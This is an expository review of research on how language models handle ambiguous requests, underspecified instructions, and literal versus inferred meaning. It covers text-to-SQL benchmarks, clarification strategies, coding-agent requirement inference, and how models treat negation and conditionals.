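In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognize ambiguity with how often they tell the user about it. They used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA collection, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the ten models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, the models nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately and asked for clarification even less often.

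The paper's title slightly overstates what the models "know", because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. None of these models is newer than GPT-4.1, but later ones also tend to answer before asking for clarification. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests without mentioning ambiguity, and both usually tried to answer straight away.

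*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people following instructions in a joint task also rarely asked about ambiguous references. They preferred to act on a guess, though some of these ambiguities caused trouble later. Models did sometimes ask. Guessing is reasonable if the other person can see the result and object to it, but riskier if the result is a number that would look equally plausible under either reading.

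### Silent choices in database queries

Analysts increasingly get numbers from a database by asking a model in plain language. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and a program runs it. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) studied requests that don't specify how to calculate the answer, such as one for the "average rental price per day" of a group of films.

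Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Reading A averages the films' daily prices:

($6/2 + $6/6) / 2 = ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00

Reading B divides the average price by the average number of days:

$6 / 4 = $1.50

Under A, every film counts equally, while under B, every rental day does. An analyst could reasonably want either, but one who sees only "$2.00" cannot tell that there was a choice.

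Choices like this can change published findings. An influential study reported that economies with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year on average. It averaged growth within each country and then averaged those figures, so a single high-debt year in one country counted as much as a long run of them in another. When critics corrected the data and counted every year equally, they found average growth of 2.2%.

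SpecBridge, a test by Xu and colleagues, uses sets of three requests that differ only in which reading they ask for. One asks explicitly for reading A, one asks explicitly for reading B, and one leaves the choice open. The prompt always tells the model to state any important assumption and to write queries for any other reading that the request supports. A wrong answer to an explicit request means that the model can't compute that reading. If the model can compute both readings but returns only one for the open request, inability to compute the other doesn't explain the omission. The researchers also count a false alarm when the model raises the choice after the wording has already settled it. They run the queries to score them, and another model judges the explanations.

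To find choices that real questions leave open, the researchers searched BIRD and Spider, two widely used benchmarks for writing SQL, for questions that a model got wrong as worded but right when given an exact description of the benchmark's own query. They then built the same kinds of choices into new requests on 12 databases. Two of the researchers checked 307 sets without seeing any model's answers and kept those where a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. After they removed types of choice that benchmark authors almost always settle the same way, 204 sets remained.

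The four models answered 80–98% of the explicit requests correctly. On the open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%, counting only the sets where the model could compute both. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed a reading, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it alone. The models very rarely treated a settled choice as open, so trouble distinguishing the two doesn't explain the missed readings.

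Some models mentioned that a request had more than one reading but answered only one. On the film request, all four models returned A. GPT-6 Luna also mentioned the choice, but only Sonnet gave B as well. The prompt had explicitly asked for other readings, so users who don't ask for them probably see even fewer.

Xu and colleagues call most of the misses failures to report. Their test shows that the models could compute the missing reading, but a model that never noticed it would get the same score as one that noticed it and didn't report it. The results for ties suggest that failing to notice is a large part of the problem. A request for the ten largest items seldom specifies what to do if two items share tenth place, and in SQL the choice is implicit in the command that limits the number of rows. Sonnet returned both readings in only one of the 22 sets about ties, compared with 68% of the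 sets about what to average over.

Models also miss readings when the ambiguity is in the wording. AMBROSIA, a 2024 benchmark, includes the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" (used as an example in Yin, Peng and colleagues, *Probing Ambiguity*, 2026). The price could apply to both or only to the wellness programs. Xu and colleagues found that even when a model could answer every explicit version of an AMBROSIA question, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time.

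### When a benchmark accepts only one reading

BIRD and Spider each compare a model's answer with a single reference answer. If a question has two readings, a model gets full marks for guessing the one the reference answer uses and none for picking the other. It gets no credit for pointing out that the question is ambiguous.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions with a second valid reading that changes the answer. The four models gave 316 answers to these questions, and 236 were wrong according to BIRD's references. But 99 of those matched the second reading, so accepting both readings raises accuracy from 25% to 57%. The correction for BIRD as a whole would be much smaller, because Xu and colleagues chose only questions where the reading affects the answer. By their count, the choice of reading changes the answer to about one in ten of BIRD's development questions.

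One of the questions is "Who is the tallest superhero?" Two superheroes tie, but BIRD's answer includes only one. Another is how many patients with a certain diagnosis have a normal level of total protein. BIRD's answer is 780 because it counts lab records, but only 37 patients fit the description. It is hard to believe anyone asking this would want 780, so calling both readings valid seems too lenient on the benchmark.

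A model can't solve this by learning one convention. When several rows tie for the highest or lowest value and the question doesn't specify whether to return one or all of them, the reference queries written for BIRD and Spider return a single row over 90% of the time. The reference queries for the questions Spider imported from two older collections do so in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that has learned to return a single row will lose marks on the imported questions, even if the wording is the same.

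### Asking the user

The obvious remedy is for the model to ask what the user means. Dutta and colleagues measured the drawbacks of asking, using a simulated user with one meaning in mind. The user corrects the model's wrong assumptions and answers questions about things they don't care about with "Please proceed with your best judgment." The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA under different instructions. Irrelevant questions count for more later in the conversation, when less remains to be settled.

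| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Conversations with none of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Revised instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask for clarification prevented about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of the conversation, and accuracy fell slightly. The trade-off was better for chart requests, which leave more choices open. The instruction raised the share of faultless conversations about charts from 20% to 30%.

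Dutta and colleagues used an automated review of 600 earlier conversations to help write the revised instructions, which specify when to ask and how precise to be. Conversations were most often faultless with these instructions on all three benchmarks. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere because the reviewed conversations came from the same benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues' system asks the user to clarify a request only when different readings give different results. One copy of a model proposes the most likely reading, and another has to find a different one. The system turns both readings into SQL queries and runs them. If the results are the same, it drops one of the readings. For the request about spas, one reading returns two places and the other returns six, so the system shows both results and asks which the user meant.

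This method needs several model calls and access to the database before it can answer the user. It also checks only the current data, so two readings that return the same result today may return different results next month. That makes it safer for a one-off question than for a query that a company will run repeatedly.

### Giving several answers

A system can also skip the question and return each reading with its own answer. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this. Their method, IntentRL, needs examples with all the correct answers but no explanations of the readings. If a request has several correct answers, the reward is

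correct answers found / correct answers that exist

If it has only one, the reward is

correct answers found / answers given

For the request about spas, giving one correct answer earns 1/2 and giving both earns 1. If the request had been clear, giving the right answer plus a wrong alternative would earn 1/2. Offering alternatives therefore raises the model's score only when a request is ambiguous.

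The trained model found every reading for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions, up from 3.8% before training. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, found every reading for 18.3% when the researchers prompted it to list them. Part of the trained model's gain comes from practice on AMBROSIA's training questions. But on AmbiQT, a benchmark it had not trained on, it still found every reading for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 38.2% for the larger model.

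The method works less well in conversation. The researchers trained another version on questions about short passages and based the reward on shared words, because no program could check the answers. This version found every reading for 61% of the ambiguous questions, up from 45.5% before training. But only 41% of the answers it gave to clear questions were correct, the same as before training. A user with a clear question would have to pick the right answer out of several.

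Yin and colleagues compared IntentRL with their own system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models had access to the whole database, IntentRL found every reading more often (82% against 76%), but its five queries per request gave about three distinct results on average, while Yin and colleagues' system returned fewer than two. When the models had only the names and structure of the tables, as companies may require for privacy, Yin and colleagues' system found every reading more often (70% against 66%).

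### Deciding first whether there is a choice

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to detect ambiguity and answer the request in separate steps. One model call lists the possible readings of the request, writing each out in full. A separate call then answers each reading, even if there is only one. The system runs the resulting queries, merges identical results, and shows the first answer with any others as alternatives.

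The researchers report that this method returns every reading of an open request 29 to 63 percentage points more often than current commercial assistants would. That comparison favors the method, because the assistants they imitated give a single answer, which can't contain both readings of a SpecBridge request. A fairer comparison is with one call that asks for all the readings at once.

| Model and method | Both readings found, of 111 SpecBridge requests | All readings found, of 90 AMBROSIA questions | Correct queries on explicit SpecBridge requests | Calls per SpecBridge request |
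|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, one call | 64 | 26 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, deciding first | 78 | 32 | 96% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, one call | 47 | 18 | 83% | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, deciding first | 62 | 37 | 94% | 2.5 |

Deciding first still helps both models and doesn't make them less accurate on clear requests. On AMBROSIA, though, this approach found every reading for only about 40% of the questions, far below IntentRL's figure. The two results come from different selections of questions, and IntentRL had trained on AMBROSIA. Even so, a small model's success suggests that noticing ambiguity depends more on training than on size.

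In simulated conversations, deciding first took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognized the reading they had in mind, which may be harder for someone who had not realized the request had more than one.

After the user chooses a meaning, many systems rewrite the request to include that choice, which can drop other details, such as a formula or a column. Xu and colleagues found that keeping the original request and adding one sentence, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration", led to correct queries 80.7% of the time. The two kinds of rewriting they tested did 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points worse.

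Showing several answers works here because running an extra query takes little compute and changes nothing. If a user asks a system to delete files or send an email, the system can't carry out every interpretation and let the user choose afterwards.

### An ambiguous question or an unreliable model?

A model that answers the same question differently on different attempts may be interpreting the question in different ways, or it may just be making mistakes. In the first case the system should ask the user what they meant, and in the second someone should check its work. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, try to tell these two causes apart for questions about medical records. One of their examples is "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", where "over 18" may refer to the patients' age now or when they were diagnosed.

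Their method, CLUES, has a model write out several readings of a question and then answer each one several times. Suppose it writes three versions and answers each three times, with these invented results:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, stable model | 400, 400, 400 | 520, 520, 520 | 610, 610, 610 |
| Clear question, unstable model | 400, 520, 610 | 400, 520, 610 | 400, 520, 610 |

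In the second row, the three versions are just paraphrases. If we pool the nine answers in each row, each number appears three times, so the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10, in both rows. But if we calculate it separately for each version, it is 0 in the first row and 1.10 in the second. We can therefore attribute variation between versions to the question and variation within a version to the model.

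Real answers can be partly alike, so CLUES uses graded similarities instead of counting exact matches. It calculates an ambiguity score from W_II, a table of how similar the readings are to one another. For the instability score, it starts with the similarities between answers, W_RR, and removes the part that the readings account for:

S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + εI)⁻¹ W_IR

Here W_IR records which answer came from which reading, W_RI is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and εI is a small correction that makes the inverse possible. The score is based on the entropy of what remains. With these similarities, simply subtracting the ambiguity score from the total entropy produced impossible negative values in 37–60% of cases, depending on the dataset.

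When the researchers supplied the readings of the medical questions, the instability score was higher for a failed question than for a successful one 76% of the time. The figure was 60% for a score based on the pooled answers, and guessing would give 50%. The instability score lost its advantage in a more realistic test where the system had to find the readings itself (65% against 69%, a difference that could be due to chance).

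Using the two scores together still helped. The researchers split the queries from the realistic test into four groups of about equal size. The error rate was 1.5% when both scores were low, 3.3% when only ambiguity was high, 3.8% when only instability was high, and 8.9% when both were high. Someone who checked only the last group would review about a quarter of the queries and catch 48 of the 95 errors.

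These error rates don't show that the diagnosis was right, because the researchers didn't test whether asking users would have prevented the errors in the ambiguous group. The method also requires nine generated queries per question, and it can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors seemed to be of this kind.

### Does ambiguity depend on what the model knows?

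Tang and colleagues argue that whether a model faces an ambiguity depends on what the model knows as well as on the request. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. The question about the snake has a world ambiguity of at least two, but its model ambiguity is one for a model that knows only the 2016 film.

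They use the second number to set a rule for what a model should do. If the model can give none of the correct answers, it should decline to answer. If it can give only one, it should give that answer, and if it can give several, it should ask which the user meant.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates the number by having the model list possible answers and then write a more specific question for each. For the answer "Sterling Holloway", the model might write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" The model then answers each new question several times, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This filters out many invented answers, but not wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

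In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar matched the answers a model could actually give better than the alternatives did. It helped small models most. On AMBROSIA, GPT-5.5 scored 49 out of 100 with CircleClar and 52 when it listed the answers once.

The distinction explains why two models may need to respond differently to the same question, but the rule works badly when a model can answer only one reading. A model that can name the cast of the 2016 film but not the 1967 one would answer "Scarlett Johansson" without qualification, which would mislead a user who meant the older film. The model may well have learned that the older film exists, and even if it hasn't, it can specify which film its answer is about. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model recognizes but can't answer.

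Their argument is also weaker for calculations. A model can recognize that "average rental price per day" has two readings without any information about the films, and the SpecBridge results show that current models can usually compute both.

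## Do models act on what an instruction says or on what its author wants?

The words of an instruction determine what would count as carrying it out, whereas the words of a statement determine what would make it true. If someone asks for a stack of three blocks without naming a colour, a red stack and a blue stack both count. As with the earlier order for filet mignon, whoever carries out the instruction has to decide what the words leave open, and can go wrong by adding too little or too much to them.

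*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of adding too little to the literal instruction. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so its owner asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, the charge has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

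*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes a block-building game in which builders can add too much to an instruction. A speaker asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for a stack of two blocks beside it. Builders naturally assume the second stack should also be blue, but one of the game's two speakers often wants another colour.

### Requirements the user doesn't know about

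To find out how often instructions are incomplete in practice, Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% before the user mentioned them. The abstract describes these as inferable "from the project", but the annotators also counted evidence that emerged during the session, such as error messages, so an agent couldn't necessarily have met them all at the start.

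The researchers then built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks with five requirements each. They started with tasks whose instructions stated everything. AI agents rewrote each instruction as if by a user who knew only part of what the task needs, and human experts checked and corrected the results. The new instructions cover none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one requirement in 50%, and two in the rest.

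An agent must be able to discover every missing requirement before it first submits its work. For each one, the task's design specifies a file, a record of past runs or an experiment that would reveal it. The records show what happened but don't contain the rule, so the agent has to infer it. In the payment task, it has to notice that orders in the log went through even though they timed out. The experts also checked that the evidence supported only one correct behaviour. Some users are mistaken as well as uninformed. One suggests splitting database text at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas.

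The agent can ask questions, but a simulated user answers them from the same partial understanding. Asking is therefore less useful here than with the ambiguous database requests discussed earlier, where users knew which reading they meant. If the work fails, the user sees a consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent gets up to four attempts. Let rᵢ be 1 if the work meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt succeeds only if

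r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ = 1

so missing one requirement is enough to fail.

Liu and colleagues gave agents either the full instruction or the partial one. They told some agents that got the partial instruction to treat it as evidence and look for what was missing ("inferring" in the table), and others to treat it as complete and infer nothing ("literal"). The table shows the percentage of tasks that the eight strongest models completed.

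| Model | Full instruction, one attempt | Inferring, first attempt | Literal, first attempt | Inferring, within four attempts | Literal, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64 | 11 | 3 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69 | 5 | 2 | 28 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 61 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75 | 22 | 3 | 59 | 23 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81 | 28 | 11 | 63 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81 | 25 | 19 | 61 | 39 |
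| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78 | 11 | 9 | 31 | 28 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 83 | 19 | 6 | 45 | 20 |

With the partial instruction, the models lost 53 to 67 points on the first attempt, even when prompted to look for missing requirements. This drop probably overstates how often agents fail in ordinary use, because every task leaves out at least three of the five requirements, whereas 44% of the real sessions began with a complete instruction. The strict rule for success also makes the drop larger, since the share of requirements the agents met fell by only 23 to 43 points. The comparison doesn't include human programmers, who might also miss unstated requirements, or any Claude or Gemini models.

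Agents found missing requirements more easily when they could run something and watch it fail. With the partial instruction, the eight models met 56–81% as many requirements as with the full one on the software tasks, and 30–66% as many on the research tasks. A missing research requirement might concern the range of values to test or the budget for an experiment, and an agent that ignores it gets no error message.

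When the user complained, the agents fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and another 15% on the one after, but 40% remained unfixed. The same models met 84% of the requirements behind those remaining problems when the full instruction stated them, so they usually had the ability. Each complaint described a consequence of the unmet requirement, and agents tended to fix that one case without working out the underlying rule.

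### Inferring the wrong thing

Liu and colleagues also audited 100 failed attempts by agents that were supposed to infer what was missing. In 25, the largest group, the agent made up its own rule and stuck to it, although the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In 10, it acted on a mistaken belief of the user's, which the project's records contradicted.

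Those 25 agents went beyond the instruction, as the prompt encouraged them to, but relied on their own idea instead of the evidence. Their mistake wasn't reading the instruction too literally. An agent that interprets instructions more freely will help its user only if it also pays attention to what it finds.

Making agents write a plan first didn't solve this. Two of the three models tested completed fewer tasks on the first attempt, and the third completed the same number. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

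### Checking before acting

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents use the evidence around them. In their main example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order without removing them, the user gets those too.

Jiang and colleagues call this instruction underspecified, but it seems to mean the items on the checklist and nothing else. An agent that buys three more items hasn't followed even the literal instruction. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to delete a payment card across several apps, and the agent deletes it from one and assumes that no other app has it. That agent hasn't followed the literal instruction either. Agents need to look for relevant information both to do exactly what a user said and to guess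 what the user left unsaid.

The researchers examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, in 11 runs the agent hadn't gathered a fact it needed, and in 10 it had overlooked one it already had. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the figures were 8 and 20. The samples are small, and another model labelled the AppWorld failures, but the results suggest that collecting more information would prevent only some of the failures.

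The system, also called ACCORD, prompts the main agent to explore first and adds a second agent that steps in before any action that changes something, such as placing an order. The second agent searches what the main agent has already seen and can look up more, but can't change anything. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the action and passes on the evidence without adding its own opinion. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, gained 10.8 points. When GPT-5-mini instead criticized and revised its own planned actions, its completion rate on the easier tasks fell from 63.7% to 60.1%.

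### Dropping an assumption that keeps failing

A sensible assumption can be wrong for a particular person. In Bila and colleagues' game, two speakers called Pia and Lisa give 20 instructions each. Eight are complete, and twelve leave out either a colour or a number of blocks. The usual assumption is that a new stack matches the last one. This is right for all of Pia's incomplete instructions but only four of Lisa's. After each round, the builder sees the structure the speaker had in mind. The builder has to learn from this feedback that the assumption is unsafe with Lisa, because she never says "I didn't mean blue", as a speaker who cancels an implicature might.

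The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each round. They remained confident about complete instructions from either speaker. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Claude also made the usual assumption equally often with both speakers.

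In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per round instead of rating their confidence. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If the usual assumption has probability p of being right, a builder who relies on it earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A builder who asks and then builds correctly earns 10 − 5 = 5. Asking therefore pays if p is below 0.75. With Pia p is 1, and with Lisa it is 1/3. Over twelve incomplete instructions from each speaker, a builder who makes no other mistakes would earn these totals:

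| Policy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions and built 85.6% correctly. Claude did best, with 89.4%, after asking Pia 8.5 questions and Lisa 9.5 on average. A few early questions to Pia make sense, because the builder doesn't yet know that she is reliable, but Gemini kept asking her about nearly every gap in her instructions. GPT-5.1's confidence in Lisa had fallen the most in the first experiment, yet it asked her no questions in the second.

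People who played an earlier version of the game did treat the speakers differently. Those who asked any questions asked them on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The comparison with the models is loose, though, because people lost no points for asking questions and got no answers.

The models noticed that Pia was easier to follow. When the researchers asked them to compare the speakers, the models said that Lisa left out information more often, although both speakers actually left it out equally often. A model that attributes Lisa's mistakes to more frequent omissions has no reason to treat Pia's omissions differently.

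### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should read instructions. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked instructions by who gave them, to give users and developers as much control as possible within clear limits. The October 2026 version keeps a ranking but puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. It describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for other evidence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

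*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that if a model follows instructions only literally, it fails in the cases its users didn't foresee, where its abilities would be most useful. OpenAI also warns that if a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model may raise a consideration but should leave the decision to the user. For example, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it.

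Users must be more explicit to change some of OpenAI's defaults than others. According to Mowshowitz, users can override what OpenAI calls user-level principles only by saying so, while context alone can override weaker defaults called guidelines. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Mowshowitz says models may use this history to fill gaps in a request but not to override its details.

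Mowshowitz approves of the discussion of letter and spirit, but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The request to split text at every comma might be a difficult case. Doing so would defeat the user's purpose, but the general principle of faithfulness doesn't clearly settle whether an agent should correct the method and say so, or ask first.

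Anthropic also publishes a document that it uses to train its models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasizes that this document explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. A reader who knows what a rule is for can work out what its author would probably want in cases that the wording doesn't cover. The reader can also use those reasons to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

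Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave, so they are weak evidence of what the models do. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Literal compliance or inference?

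One argument for literal compliance is that the user has the authority to decide, even if they decide badly. Another is that when an agent does exactly what its instructions say, users can foresee the result and change the wording if they don't like it.

There is good evidence that complete instructions make agents more reliable. Bila and colleagues' three models built more than 95% of the fully specified structures correctly, whichever speaker gave the instructions. Liu and colleagues' results show that a user can also achieve a lot by correcting a literal agent. Each of the eight models completed more tasks within four attempts in literal mode than on its first attempt when inferring. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, completed 39% of tasks within four literal attempts and 25% on its first attempt when inferring. Models did better still when they both inferred the user's meaning and received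 corrections.

But correction works only after somebody notices a failure, and in the payment example that means after customers have paid twice. Users also can't write down requirements they don't know about, which is the main argument for inference. On the first attempt, the share of missing requirements met was 16 to 34 points higher for the agents that looked for them than for the literal agents, and the agents that looked were still ahead after four attempts.

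This evidence covers only some of the things that an agent might infer. Liu and colleagues designed requirements that any reasonable project owner would need, such as not charging a shop's customers twice. An agent that discovers such a requirement is working out what the user's goal demands, so it doesn't challenge the user's authority. But in the earlier example of the average rental price, no record in the database can show which average the analyst wants, so an agent that silently picks one makes the analyst's choice for them. In the real coding sessions, annotators thought that nearly half of the useful requirements users added later were ones an agent couldn't reasonably have inferred. The agent would have had to ask about those or wait for the user to mention them.

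## How reliably do models work out what a sentence strictly says?

Readers have to know what a sentence literally says before they can decide whether its author meant something more. Most sentences are new to them, so they can't rely on memorized meanings. The usual explanation for how they understand new sentences is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" mean different things because the same words are arranged differently.

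"No more than two of the five reviewers failed to reject the paper" is hard to take in at a glance, but it is easy to work out from the inside. Suppose r reviewers rejected the paper. If "failed to" just means "did not", the number who failed to reject it is 5 − r. The sentence puts that number at two or fewer:

5 − r ≤ 2, so r ≥ 3

The sentence is therefore true exactly when at least three reviewers rejected the paper. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), "Most As are B" is true when the As that are B outnumber the As that are not. With five reviewers, that also means at least three rejections, so the sentence has the same truth conditions as "Most of the five reviewers rejected the paper."

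The parts of a sentence also determine what it entails. After "no more than two", we can replace a general description with a more specific one. For example, if no more than two reviewers replied, then no more than two replied on time. Adding "failed to" reverses the direction again, so we can replace a specific description with a more general one. If no more than two reviewers failed to reject the paper on time, then no more than two failed to reject it at all. A reader who misses one of the reversals will get the direction of the inference wrong.

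Some sentences don't allow such a calculation. "Few reviewers replied" has no definite truth conditions until context supplies a number, as *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains. "A reviewer read every paper" has two readings, depending on whether the same reviewer read them all. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) found that most models, like people, preferred the reading that follows the order of the words.

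Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that neural networks of the time couldn't combine known parts systematically, and so were poor models of the mind. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence on language models more encouraging, but notes that the statistics of their training data can still interfere with systematic reasoning.

### Negation

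Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This gave them 105,048 pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second question. But when the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models were generally more likely to repeat the original answer when they were more confident of it.

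These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat "not" as a slip. Another question is "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna screen the items, and it rejected 17% of them. Three of the researchers also checked a sample, and all three agreed on whether the negation covered the whole question for only 77% of the items. The researchers didn't measure how often people repeat the original answer.

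Models can do much better when negation appears inside an argument. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three patterns of inference.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside open models for the source of the repeated answers. In Gemma 3 12B, adding a negation moved the hidden state of the prompt's last token in a similar direction whatever the question was. Subtracting the average shift brought the original answer back in up to 48.6% of cases. After the shift, some attention heads retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, while other parts of the model promote a default answer of the right kind, such as "Paris". This often works, but unlike a rule that excluded the original answer, it fails when the support for "Madrid" is too strong or when the default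 answer is the one the model should exclude.

### Conditionals

Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50." The lawn has not been mowed. Strictly, her sentence leaves open whether Paul got €50, since he could have earned the money by cooking dinner. But when asked whether he got it, based on what Mary says, most people say no.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues put such questions to 25 models and 313 people in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), using 54 items in each of four languages. Models and people did equally well on control items, where the "if" part was true. When it was false, people gave the expected "no" to questions like the one about Paul more than 88% of the time. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept closely to the logician's "if" and so scored badly. Eight others read every "if" as "if and only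 if". That reading suits the lawn example but not "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". People concluded from that sentence 57% of the time that there was pizza whether or not John was hungry.

Morosi and colleagues call the models good at literal meaning and poor at inferred meaning. The control results support the claim about literal meaning, though the other items are a weak test of it. The strictly correct answer about Paul is that we can't tell, but the researchers sorted every model's answer into true or false.

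Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested the literal side more directly with 200 short arguments. Their four open reasoning models were nearly perfect where textbook logic and everyday judgment agree. Where the two disagree, the models tended to side with the textbook, much as longer reasoning made many models read "some" and "or" literally. For example, they accepted nearly all arguments like this one:

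Seven is not an even number. Therefore, if seven is an even number, somebody is whistling next door.

This inference is valid for the logician's "if", since the first part of the conditional is false. The researchers count accepting it as a failure of everyday reasoning. Accepting it is also a mistake about literal meaning only if the English "if" has different truth conditions from the logician's, which philosophers dispute. Annotators with expertise in logic chose the items, and the study has no scores from ordinary people.

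### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, even if all of them are false. This one is valid, provided that there are any canines:

All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

With invented words, the same argument might be "All blips are tams. All blips are zorbs. Therefore, some zorbs are tams." Nobody has beliefs about zorbs, so only the argument's form can guide the answer. The opposite misleading case is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, such as "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines."

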